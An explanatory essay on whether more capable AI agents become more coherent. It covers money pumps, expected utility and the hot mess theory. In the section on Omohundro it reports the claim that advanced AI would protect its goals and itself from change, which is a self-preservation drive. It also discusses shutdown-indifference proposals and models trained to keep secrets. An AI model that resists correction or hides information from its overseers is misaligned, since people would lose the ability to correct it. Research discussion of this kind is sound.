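# Degrees of coherence in agents: language models compared with humans

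## What it means for an agent to be more or less coherent

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program that books flights. Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent set of goals and do not undercut one another. Someone who saves for a house all year and gambles the savings away every December is less coherent than someone who only saves or someone who only gambles. The idea comes from the theory of rational choice in philosophy and economics. AI researchers now use it because companies are building agents from language models, the systems behind chatbots, and people disagree about whether these agents will pursue goals more consistently as they become more capable.

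People also call a text coherent when its sentences follow from one another and a reader can make sense of the whole. An agent can produce coherent text without being a coherent agent. For example, a program may explain each of its steps clearly even though the fourth step undoes the second.

Philosophers usually describe coherence in terms of mental states. Worsnip, in *Coherence*, calls a set of mental states coherent when they "fit together" and incoherent when they "clash". Suppose someone intends to catch the noon train, believes that catching it means leaving now, and intends not to leave now. We can see the clash without knowing anything about trains because it comes from the pattern of the states rather than their content. The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) needed a version that would apply to ants and corporations as well as people, and so asked how well one fixed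 utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour matches a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein concedes that "coherent" has no accepted, objectively measurable definition, and offers all three wordings hoping that they are less ambiguous together than any one alone.

### Preferences as numbers

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not be amounts of money, and their scale is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to measuring temperature. Two utility functions can represent the same preferences with different numbers, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperature with different numbers.

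Most choices have uncertain results, and for these the theory uses expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The encyclopedia's example is a cook deciding whether to add one more egg, possibly rotten, to an omelette. Suppose a large omelette has a utility of 10 for the cook, a small one 8 and a ruined one 0. If the chance that the egg is rotten is 10%, adding it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is higher than the certain 8 from leaving it out. If the chance is 30%, the expected utility of adding it falls to 7, so the cook should leave it out.

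Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and theorems connect this rule to a short list of consistency conditions on preferences. Typical people do not conform to the rule. The theory does not specify how much a cook should like omelettes. But if a cook thinks an egg has a 10% chance of being bad, and using it still has the higher expected utility given the cook's own utilities, then refusing it is inconsistent with those utilities and beliefs.

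### Going round in a circle

The standard illustration of incoherence is an agent whose preferences form a loop. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay 1 unit of money to swap the worse item in any pair for the better one. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 3 |

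The agent welcomed every swap, but it now has what it started with and is 3 units poorer. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of the subject, describes a new professor in 1955 whose dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor has the original contract back and has lost $60, and the dean can offer the same changes again.

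No utility function fits these preferences. A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, so A's number would have to be higher than itself. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a forum essay that uses the same loop with a cookie, a carrot and a pizza, notes that the only way to avoid the contradiction is to give all three the same number. But an agent with equal numbers for all three would be indifferent between them and have no reason to pay to swap them.

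An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid this trick by reasoning backwards. It would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A and less money. It prefers C to that, so it takes the first swap, keeps C and stops. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that foresight defeats this simple version, then builds one that it does not defeat. The agent holds A. The trader first offers to let it keep A for a small fee and go home. If it refuses, the trader will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The agent foresees that it would take C at the last offer. It prefers B to C, so it would take B at the second offer. It prefers A, even minus the fee, to B, so it pays the fee at the first offer. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but foresight does not prevent the loss because the fault lies in its preferences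 rather than its planning.

An agent with cyclic preferences may act on them only some of the time. A trader offers 100 times to swap the item the agent holds for the next one in the loop, charging 1 unit per swap. An agent that accepts 20% of the offers loses about 20 units (usually between 12 and 28, if each acceptance is a matter of chance). One that accepts 90% loses about 90 units, and 90 swaps take it round the loop thirty times and back to A, so it has bought nothing. Both agents can be money-pumped, but calling them both "incoherent" leaves out that the second loses more than four times as much as the first.

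The loss is only a rough measure of coherence, though. It depends on the price of each swap as well as the agent's preferences. At a hundredth of a unit per swap, the second agent would lose less than 1 unit. The loss also depends on the agent's surroundings, since an agent that never meets such a trader loses nothing. A stone loses nothing either, because it accepts no offers. Researchers have proposed several numerical measures of coherence and related properties, which do not all measure the same thing.

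*Coherence of Caches and Agents* acknowledges that any behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that assigns a high number to exactly that course of behaviour and a low number to every other. An agent that pays to trade in circles could therefore also be defended as perfectly coherent, on the grounds that this is what it wants. Coherence rules out behaviour only if the agent's goals concern results, such as what it holds when the trading stops, and the essay argues that coherence constrains behaviour most when those results lie far in the future. *Money-Pump Arguments* blocks a similar defence by counting two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to care about the difference.

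### Intelligence, good goals and goal-directedness

Intelligence here means the capability to solve problems, and coherence means how much of that capability is directed toward the same goal. A thermostat is about as coherent as anything can be, because everything it does serves its one goal, but it is not intelligent. A brilliant person may start four projects that compete for the same evenings and finish none. Sohl-Dickstein separated the two properties by asking volunteers to rank various entities by intelligence while disregarding, as far as possible, how effectively each entity used its capabilities. Whether intelligence and coherence rise together is an empirical question, so the definition of coherence should not assume an answer.

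Coherence does not show whether an agent's goals are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate. The agent in the money pump could repair its preferences by reversing any one of the three, and coherence gives no reason to prefer one reversal over another. A swindler with steady goals can be more coherent than a kind person who wavers. The point has some importance for AI because a system can go wrong either by single-mindedly pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend or by acting in ways that serve no consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein compares the second kind of failure to industrial accidents.

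Coherence is most easily confused with goal-directedness, the degree to which an agent's behaviour is explained by its pursuing a goal. Researchers usually test for goal-directedness by naming a candidate goal and comparing what the agent does with the best way of reaching it, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) also corrects for ability, defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In one of its tasks, an agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it may measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. An agent that is bad at estimating heights can still score full marks by doing its best with the ability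 it has, while one that estimates well but measures each block only once does not.

Such a hasty builder may still be coherent. It could care about both speed and height and trade them off consistently. Goal-directedness is relative to a goal that somebody has named, whereas coherence depends on whether any one set of goals would make sense of everything the agent does.

### At one moment and over time

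*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rationality at a time from rationality over time. Its example of the first kind of failure is believing at the same moment that Paris is in France and that it is not. The looped preferences are also a failure of this kind, because the agent holds all three from the start, even though it takes a few trades to expose them.

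Consistency over time means keeping to a goal. Suppose an agent prefers A to B on even days and B to A on odd days, and pays 1 unit to swap each morning. Its preferences never conflict on any single day, but after 100 days it has spent 100 units switching back and forth. A commenter in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a 2026 forum discussion, describes a more familiar case, a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment even though their record makes the outcome clear. An agent can also be consistent over time but not at a single moment, like a scientist who holds contradictory political opinions but works on one problem for thirty years.

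An agent can change course and still be coherent. Someone who decides against buying a house after learning that its foundations are cracked has responded to evidence, and going ahead would have served their goals worse. An agent is less coherent when it drifts, forgets or reverses itself without having learned anything that would justify the change. An observer cannot always tell these cases apart.

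Judging whether a language model's beliefs are coherent assumes that it has beliefs, which is open to doubt. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an irrational person, who breaks the norms of rationality, from a toaster, to which the norms do not apply. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because that training does not aim at truth, but that further training that rewards truthful answers can give it beliefs. Defining coherence by choices and actions avoids much of this difficulty, because a money pump can be tried on anything that trades, whether or not it has beliefs.

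### Language model agents and takeoff

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that it stops after each answer and has no memory between calls. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model can output a request to run a program or search the web, and the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new text. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and calls the software that runs the loop the "harness", but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms.

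A rollout is one continuous run, from the instructions to the last action. It may be a single reply or hundreds of steps of work on a piece of software. A model's behaviour varies between rollouts even when the task is identical. This kind of inconsistency has no close human counterpart, because nobody can put the same person in an identical situation thirty times and compare the results. Anthropic also notes that testing an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. If an agent forgets its goal halfway through a job, the fault may lie in the model or in scaffold software that dropped the goal from the text the model was reading. Changing the scaffold can therefore make an agent more or less coherent even if the model stays the same.

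Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* places its end at a system capable enough to control the fate of civilisation, and describes a long dispute over whether takeoff would be slow, taking years or decades, or fast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides it into milestones, including the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Coherence matters to takeoff because the research that would drive it consists largely of long projects, and an agent that keeps undoing its own work accomplishes less than its scores on short tests would suggest.

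A common argument that superintelligence is dangerous assumes it would pursue its goal more consistently than any human or human institution has. Sohl-Dickstein doubts this because humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and are incoherent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines whether very capable AI will fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended or by taking actions that further no goal. It studies one narrow kind of inconsistency, variation between repeated attempts at the same task, and finds that larger models vary more in some settings and less in others. Some critics reply that an agent must work coherently over time to solve new and difficult problems, so AI that gains the kind of capability companies are trying to build will also become more coherent. They disagree about whether more capable agents are in general more coherent, and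 also about how coherent humans and current language models are, which should be easier to establish.

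## The view that capability brings coherence

People who expect more capable agents to be more coherent usually give one of two reasons. One is that incoherence is wasteful, so a capable agent will either notice the waste and stop it or lose out to agents that waste less. The other is that no agent can finish a long, difficult task while constantly changing its goals, so any agent that finishes such tasks must already be fairly coherent. The argument from waste is older and has attracted most of the criticism.

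### The argument from waste

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument about machines that can rewrite themselves. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement leads such systems towards a design that comes from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of economics, the source of modern expected utility theory. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) listed tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He argued that a self-improving system will clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function, and that in almost all cases it will protect that function from change. It will also protect itself and gather resources. AI safety researchers care about the argument largely because of these later steps, since a machine that has clear goals and protects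 them is hard to correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out the reasoning about waste in more detail. The central idea of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the dominated strategy, a way of acting that is strictly worse than some other way the agent could have acted. Paying to go round a loop of preferences is one example, but an agent can waste resources without having a loop. Alice, who likes both apples and oranges, makes three trades:

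| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice has lost three apples and gained nothing. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and the second only if it is worth at most two. No single exchange rate fits both trades, and she lost the apples because she used two different rates.

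The same reasoning applies to someone who would hate to put a price on what they care about. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, switching to the machine would save two more lives and leave $900,000 unspent. An administrator who has made every such improvement will have acted as if a life had one price, even without ever thinking of a number. For example, they might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more. Very large options can be exceptions, because the hospital may not be able to afford one even when its cost per life is low.

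An agent's beliefs also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. It would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and up to 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. Anyone who sells it both tickets at those prices collects $1.30 and pays out $1, however the coin lands.

From examples like these to a prediction about AI, the argument takes five steps:

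1. The agent cares about results, and would rather have more of what it wants than less.
2. If its choices fit no single set of preferences, some other way of choosing would get it more of one thing it wants and no less of any other.
3. A more capable agent is better at finding improvements, including improvements to its own behaviour.
4. So it has a reason, by its own standards, to repair its preferences, and it is better able to do so.
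5. If it does not repair them, its designers may do so, or agents that waste less may displace it.

The agent may never be perfectly coherent, because in complicated problems checking every choice against every other takes too much computation. Yudkowsky accepts this but adds that if a powerful AI cannot find the remaining inconsistencies, humans probably cannot either, so the AI will look coherent to us. This is a weaker claim than predicting that the AI will be coherent, since a very capable agent might waste a great deal in ways that no human would notice.

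The fifth step does not depend on the agent noticing anything. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour led to high scores. If the score depends on the final result, an attempt that goes in circles scores worse than one that goes straight to the result, so circling becomes rarer. Natural selection works on animals in a similar way, which may be why most animals usually behave as though they rank their desires.

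### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the theorems in this argument predict nothing on their own. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), starts from the familiar point that any behaviour maximises the utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. With h for everything that has happened so far and a for an action, the recipe is

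U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

(One detail needs care. The function has to give 0 for ever after a single departure, or the agent might depart once in order to collect more later.)

Shah's example is a robot that twitches because a random number generator controls its motors. It maximises the function above perfectly, so it is as coherent as an agent can be in the theorems' sense, yet it is not trying to achieve anything. It will not gather resources or resist being switched off. If the theorems are compatible with this robot, the fact that an AI maximises a utility function is not by itself a reason to fear it. Someone who accepts this can still expect companies to build goal-directed AI, but needs another reason to expect it, such as what customers will pay for.

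The objection succeeds against any attempt to infer dangerous AI directly from the theorems. It shows how heavily the argument from waste depends on the first of its five steps, because the argument needs an agent that cares about results, and no theorem guarantees one. Suppose a class of teenagers plays a stock market game with pretend money, and they all want to push share prices to numbers they find funny rather than finish rich. They will pass up easy profits, and it would be silly to call them incoherent for that.

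Defenders of the argument can reply that, in the stock market game, the students who chase funny numbers soon run out of pretend money, after which any student who does care about money makes most of the trades. Competition can therefore make the missing premise true, provided that the losers lose influence. Developers can also make it true by scoring models on results. Neither is certain to happen, but people can check whether either does, which is better than trying to settle the matter with a theorem.

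In a reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez points out that Shah's recipe makes every object in the universe a perfect maximiser, but that thinking of an object this way is only sometimes a good idea. An observer would have to know every twitch of the twitching robot to write down its utility function, so the function can't help predict the next twitch. Assuming that a chess program wants to win does help predict its play, even against moves nobody has tried on it before. Fernandez argues that if modelling something as a utility maximiser is useful to you, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. Some objects may have no utility function simple enough to be useful in this way.

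### A pressure rather than a proof

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks Shah's objection misses what matters about coherence. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) agrees that no behaviour is logically impossible for a coherent agent, but argues that a prediction about AI only requires some behaviours to be more likely than others.

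Shah's recipe also describes the agent from the outside, and an agent whose behavior fits a consistent story may still be inconsistent inside. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is chatting happily. The other is arguing because one of them wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. The cars look the same from the street, but anyone who knew about the argument would expect the second car to drive off eventually. Similarly, an agent whose preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if some strange utility function fits everything it has done so far.

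Grace also imagines an assistant program buying a gym membership for its owner. It agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership to get morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. If the program wants a good membership and more money for its owner, but weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, its own preferences give it a reason to weigh them consistently. It would have no such reason if it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

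Grace guesses that agents that repair themselves mostly end up close to where they started, so they would become more goal-directed instead of turning into something like the twitching robot. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue. Repaired agents would also waste less effort, and so have more effect on the world. A company that goes through three chief executives with different ideas, one expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside the core business, gets less done than it would under any one of them. Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses and has not tested them.

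AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, lists conditions that must hold before a money pump would lead an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which is difficult if it lies in the relations between thousands of preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. The agent must respond to the prospect of loss by wanting to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. AI Impacts adds that, for all anyone knows, the pressure to become coherent may often be too weak to matter.

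The pressure toward coherence seems to be weak, or at least slow, in humans, who are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Grace warns against reading too much into this, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution that long. People can also benefit from some inconsistency, since hypocrisy is useful to a social animal. An AI that could edit its own preferences directly might become consistent more easily than a person trying to break a habit.

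The condition about responding to loss raises a harder problem: whether an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. Grace admits to not knowing. The agent in the money pump lost money, but it preferred every swap to no swap. It could conclude that the swaps were mistakes, but it could equally conclude that money matters less than it thought.

Suppose an agent treats an apple as worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. It would pay $2 for an apple, then sell the apple for $1, and regard both trades as fair. So it implicitly treats $1 and $2 as equally good, which means that an extra dollar is worth nothing to it. The inconsistency also affects anything else it values in dollars. For example, a loaf of bread worth $2 is worth both one apple and two apples. From this position, the agent can justify becoming less coherent just as well as becoming more coherent.

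People do not seem to reason like this. Someone who discovers that they have been paying twice for the same thing is annoyed and stops, probably because some preferences take priority over others. A general wish not to waste money can override a habit of accepting small offers. Whether an AI has anything similar depends on how its developers built and trained it. The version of the argument that relies on selection avoids the problem, since an agent that loses money has less of it whether or not it objects to the loss.

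### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the argument at an earlier point. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denies that there is any theorem of the kind that AI safety writers had been citing for about fifteen years, one proving that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. The best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, concerns an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions:

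- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed, at the same odds, with a third option.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

The theorem establishes that an agent satisfying all four conditions acts as an expected utility maximiser, but not that an agent violating one of them will lose anything. Showing that would take a separate argument for each condition, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

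Someone choosing between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo may have no preference. If they were exactly indifferent, an extra €100 a year for the Oslo job would make them prefer Oslo. Often they remain undecided, which means their preferences have a gap. No utility function can describe this, because it would have to assign Lisbon the same number as both Oslo and Oslo with the raise, even though they prefer Oslo with the raise to Oslo without it.

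A trader might try to exploit the gap. The person has the Lisbon job, and the trader offers to swap it for the Oslo job, then to swap Oslo for the Lisbon job at lower pay. The person has no reason to refuse either swap, but accepting both leaves them with a worse version of the job they started with. Thornley suggests preventing this by never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up Lisbon at full pay declines Lisbon at lower pay and keeps the Oslo job, so they avoid the loss even though the gap in their preferences remains.

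Gaps in an agent's preferences might be useful for safety. Thornley has proposed building AI that has no preference between being switched off earlier and later, in the hope that it would not spend effort on preventing either. If capable agents inevitably fill in their gaps, the plan will not keep working.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on AI safety, argue that agents will tend to fill them in. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), the agent is a committee of two people, John and David, who must share a pizza. They accept a new topping only if both prefer it to the one they have. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

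| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so their preferences as a pair have gaps. Suppose they get one offer. Half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. They refuse both offers, and on average David gets 2 and John gets 1.5. If they sign a contract in advance to give up both vetoes, David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. The pair now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so the gaps are gone.

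The contract needs adjusting when some offers come up more often than others. If the anchovy-to-pepperoni case comes up three quarters of the time, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25 when both give up their vetoes completely. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability one third. They then have anchovy as often as when both kept their vetoes, but pepperoni replaces mushroom a quarter of the time. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell claim more generally that an agent with gaps of this kind can always fill them in some random way that better satisfies its original preferences.

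However, the loss in this example comes partly from the committee's short-sightedness. If an agent with the same gaps in its preferences could foresee the pepperoni, it would accept anchovy as a step towards it and would need no contract. An agent that cannot look ahead never learns that it missed the pepperoni, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for agents to ignore the future when trading but consider it carefully when signing contracts. They suggest that the foresight might come instead from a designer, evolution or a training process.

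That suggestion changes the conclusion, because the pressure now comes from whoever or whatever shapes the agent and depends on what they expect to happen. Suppose an agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, and it is equally likely that choosing B would have led to an improved A and that choosing A would have led to an improved B. The chance that the agent misses an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so giving it a firm preference for A or B would not help. Some defenders of the argument add that Thornley's policy fills the gaps anyway, one decision at a time, because every option the agent turns down limits what it will accept later. Even so, Thornley seems to be right that a capable agent with gaps can avoid wasting anything. This leaves mostly the fifth step of the argument from waste, about designers and competition.

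### The argument from long tasks

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (November 2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave an argument that doesn't rely on a theorem. Soares was responding to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and who asked when those worried about AI agents would admit their mistake. Models at the time were also poor at long tasks, such as large new engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Soares argued that this was more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want anything.

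An AI "wants" an outcome, in the sense used here, if it brings the outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it removed an orange, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, though only within the game, because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does.

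Long real-world tasks run into problems that nobody planned for, such as a supplier going bankrupt or tests failing for a reason unrelated to the code. An agent that changes targets after every surprise will not reach its original one, so an agent that reliably completes such tasks must keep returning to the same target. That is all Soares means by "wanting". He also argues that the target need not be the one the agent's developers had in mind. Evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, but humans came to want good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control.

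This argument holds up better against the objections above. A twitching robot satisfies the theorems but cannot build a bridge. Gaps in an agent's preferences don't undermine the argument either, since an engineer with no opinion about Lisbon and Oslo can still finish the bridge. The argument's weakness is that it is nearly true by definition, as Soares more or less admits. If succeeding at long tasks means steering towards a result despite obstacles, then agents that succeed will steer. This leaves open how much of the agent's behaviour the steering has to cover, and for how long.

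Some critics think an AI can do long tasks without wanting much. For example, it could write a novel with foreshadowing by deciding what will happen, making notes, and writing each chapter from them. It would only have to follow the instructions it has at each point, without any further ambition. The usual reply is that an AI that reliably pursues whatever it is instructed to pursue still wants things in Soares's sense. This is correct, but it weakens the view considerably, because such wants can last only as long as the instructions do.

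A related claim, common in forum discussions, is that the need for coherence comes from the task rather than from the mind carrying it out. Anything that carries out a complicated task has to direct hundreds of actions toward one result, perhaps across several fields and over several months. The longer and more varied the task, the more the whole process will resemble an agent with that task as its goal, whether the process is a person, a firm or a language model in a scaffold. Companies are competing to build AI that can work for longer without supervision, so on this view they are in effect already paying to make AI more coherent.

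I find this the most convincing form of the case, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the argument from waste was meant to. Someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand is extremely coherent for twenty minutes. Afterwards they may go back to a life full of half-finished projects. If tasks create coherence, an AI could be coherent in every job it does while its separate jobs serve no common purpose. (Whether the agent is then the model or the single rollout is a question for later.)

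### What makes people capable

Human experience also casts doubt on the idea that gaining ability makes a mind coherent. People who want to achieve more tend to earn money, befriend the powerful and study subjects that bear on their plans, while people who want to be more coherent go for long walks to think about what they really want, try out different ways of living, or take psychedelic mushrooms. Some people who seriously pursue coherence don't accomplish much else.

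A plausible reason for the difference is that agents become capable mostly by learning about the world, whereas they become coherent by learning about themselves and changing what they find. An agent with limited time or computing power has to divide it between the two. Children and language models also absorb many conflicting habits from other people's behaviour well before they can examine any of them. By the time they can, they have a lot of conflicts to resolve, and they can do most of what they want without resolving them.

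A fair reply is that taking mushrooms is not a very good example of coherence, and that people who succeed at building a company seldom get in their own way while building it. But the link between capability and coherence has to be more than a matter of definition. If only people whose plans worked out count as capable, it is no surprise that capable people's actions fit together.

People also fix some of their own inconsistencies, much as the argument from waste predicts. Someone who knows they will want to scroll through their phone at midnight, and disapproves of this at noon, may start leaving the phone in another room. People would presumably do this more often if they understood and controlled their own behaviour better. Leaving the phone elsewhere fixes only one habit, though, and the same person can stay inconsistent about food, money and work. A capable AI might be far better than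 people at fixing its own inconsistencies, or it might build a successor with a simpler goal. Either would support the view that capability brings coherence, but only for agents that can change themselves or their successors and choose to do so.

Some AI safety researchers accept that long tasks require a kind of coherence but doubt that coherence, as they would measure it, will rise as models become more capable. In one possible test, developers train a model on varied examples to deny knowing something it knows, such as who won the 2024 US elections. Someone who doesn't know the answer then tries to get it out of the model. A model that fully served the goal of keeping the secret would keep it however the question was asked. These researchers expect that getting the answer will not be very hard, and they see no reason why smarter models should be much better at keeping the secret. This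 is a guess, and the results could go the other way.

As a model becomes more capable, it could become more coherent in some ways and make no progress in others. To be worth its full price, a very capable agent would have to keep to a goal for a long time, even when other people try to trick it into doing something else, such as emptying its owner's bank account. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to train for that. They have much less incentive to train a model to stay consistent when someone controls all of its inputs and its scaffold, or to hide a purpose across situations that its training never covered. Sohl-Dickstein goes further and proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, partly because serving a single goal is a strong constraint, which should be harder for a more complex system to satisfy.

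## The view that intelligent agents can stay incoherent

Sohl-Dickstein named this proposal the hot mess theory. In its strong form, smarter agents tend to be less coherent than less intelligent ones of a similar kind. In its weaker form, becoming smarter just does not reliably make an agent more coherent. The weaker form has better evidence, and even it casts doubt on the expectation that a superintelligence would pursue one goal relentlessly.

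Sohl-Dickstein argued that when language models misbehaved in 2023, they did something poorly thought out and were almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions. A small change in the wording of the request, or in the random numbers used to choose the model's words, could have led to quite different behavior.

Sohl-Dickstein gives two reasons why training a model to improve its score on an objective doesn't guarantee coherence. First, a finished model is mostly used in situations where the training objective no longer applies, as when a model trained to predict the next word of a web page is used to book a flight. Second, the objective in reinforcement learning usually isn't fixed, because the model learns partly from outdated attempts and alongside other models that are also changing.

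A smarter agent also has more ways to work against its own goals. A person may run the heater on a cold day with the window open, which a thermostat can't do because it doesn't control the window. A commenter in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* makes a similar comparison with a baby, which has perhaps five actions and uses them fairly well to get fed and put to sleep. As an adult, the same person can do far more, but their actions fit together less well. They may have taken up acrobatics and learned just enough from a mathematics textbook to solve its exercises, without connecting either to the rest of their life.

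### A survey of sixty entities

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had a PhD or were working towards one, and who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them wrote lists, one each of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. The lists came to 60 entities. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and sorted by intelligence.)

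Sohl-Dickstein asked the people sorting by coherence one question that combined his three wordings, about a fixed utility function, consistent goals and being "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He told them to judge machine learning models by their behavior in use and ignore their training. He did not tell anyone the hypothesis, and he shuffled the entities separately for each person. Each person judged only one of the two properties, so nobody could make one ranking fit the other.

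Sohl-Dickstein then averaged the rankings. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the more intelligent members of each group were ranked less coherent on average. But the three groups did not share a single trend. At the same judged intelligence, machine learning models were ranked far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution might explain this gap, because greater intelligence lasts in a species only if the animals use it to survive and breed.

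Comparisons between the groups are less reliable than comparisons within them. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human, because organisations consist of humans and the rater could think of no better way to compare the two. One reader of the published rankings reported that only two of the five intelligence raters had placed GPT-3, a language model from 2020, above an oak tree.

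The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed greatly. The downward trend was still larger than the statistical uncertainty in the averages. However, averaging doesn't help much if the six raters understood the question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the disagreement should make us suspicious about what the survey measured, and he presents it as a pilot experiment with suggestive rather than definitive results.

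The raters may have been judging how easy each entity is to describe. A rat in a box with a lever that releases water might soon pull the lever, while an oak tree never would, however dry it got. The rat is better at pursuing water, but the oak could still rank as more coherent because everything it does can be described in a few sentences. Sohl-Dickstein raises a similar worry, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that we don't understand.

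The lists may also have created part of the pattern. If an organisation can become well known either by employing clever people or by sticking to one purpose, a list of well-known organisations will leave out most of those that do neither. Among the rest, the clever ones will tend to be less single-minded, even if the two properties are unrelated in organisations generally. This is less of a problem for the plants and animals, which showed the same trend. Still, the survey is better evidence about how scientists use the word "coherent" than about how coherent organisms or organisations are.

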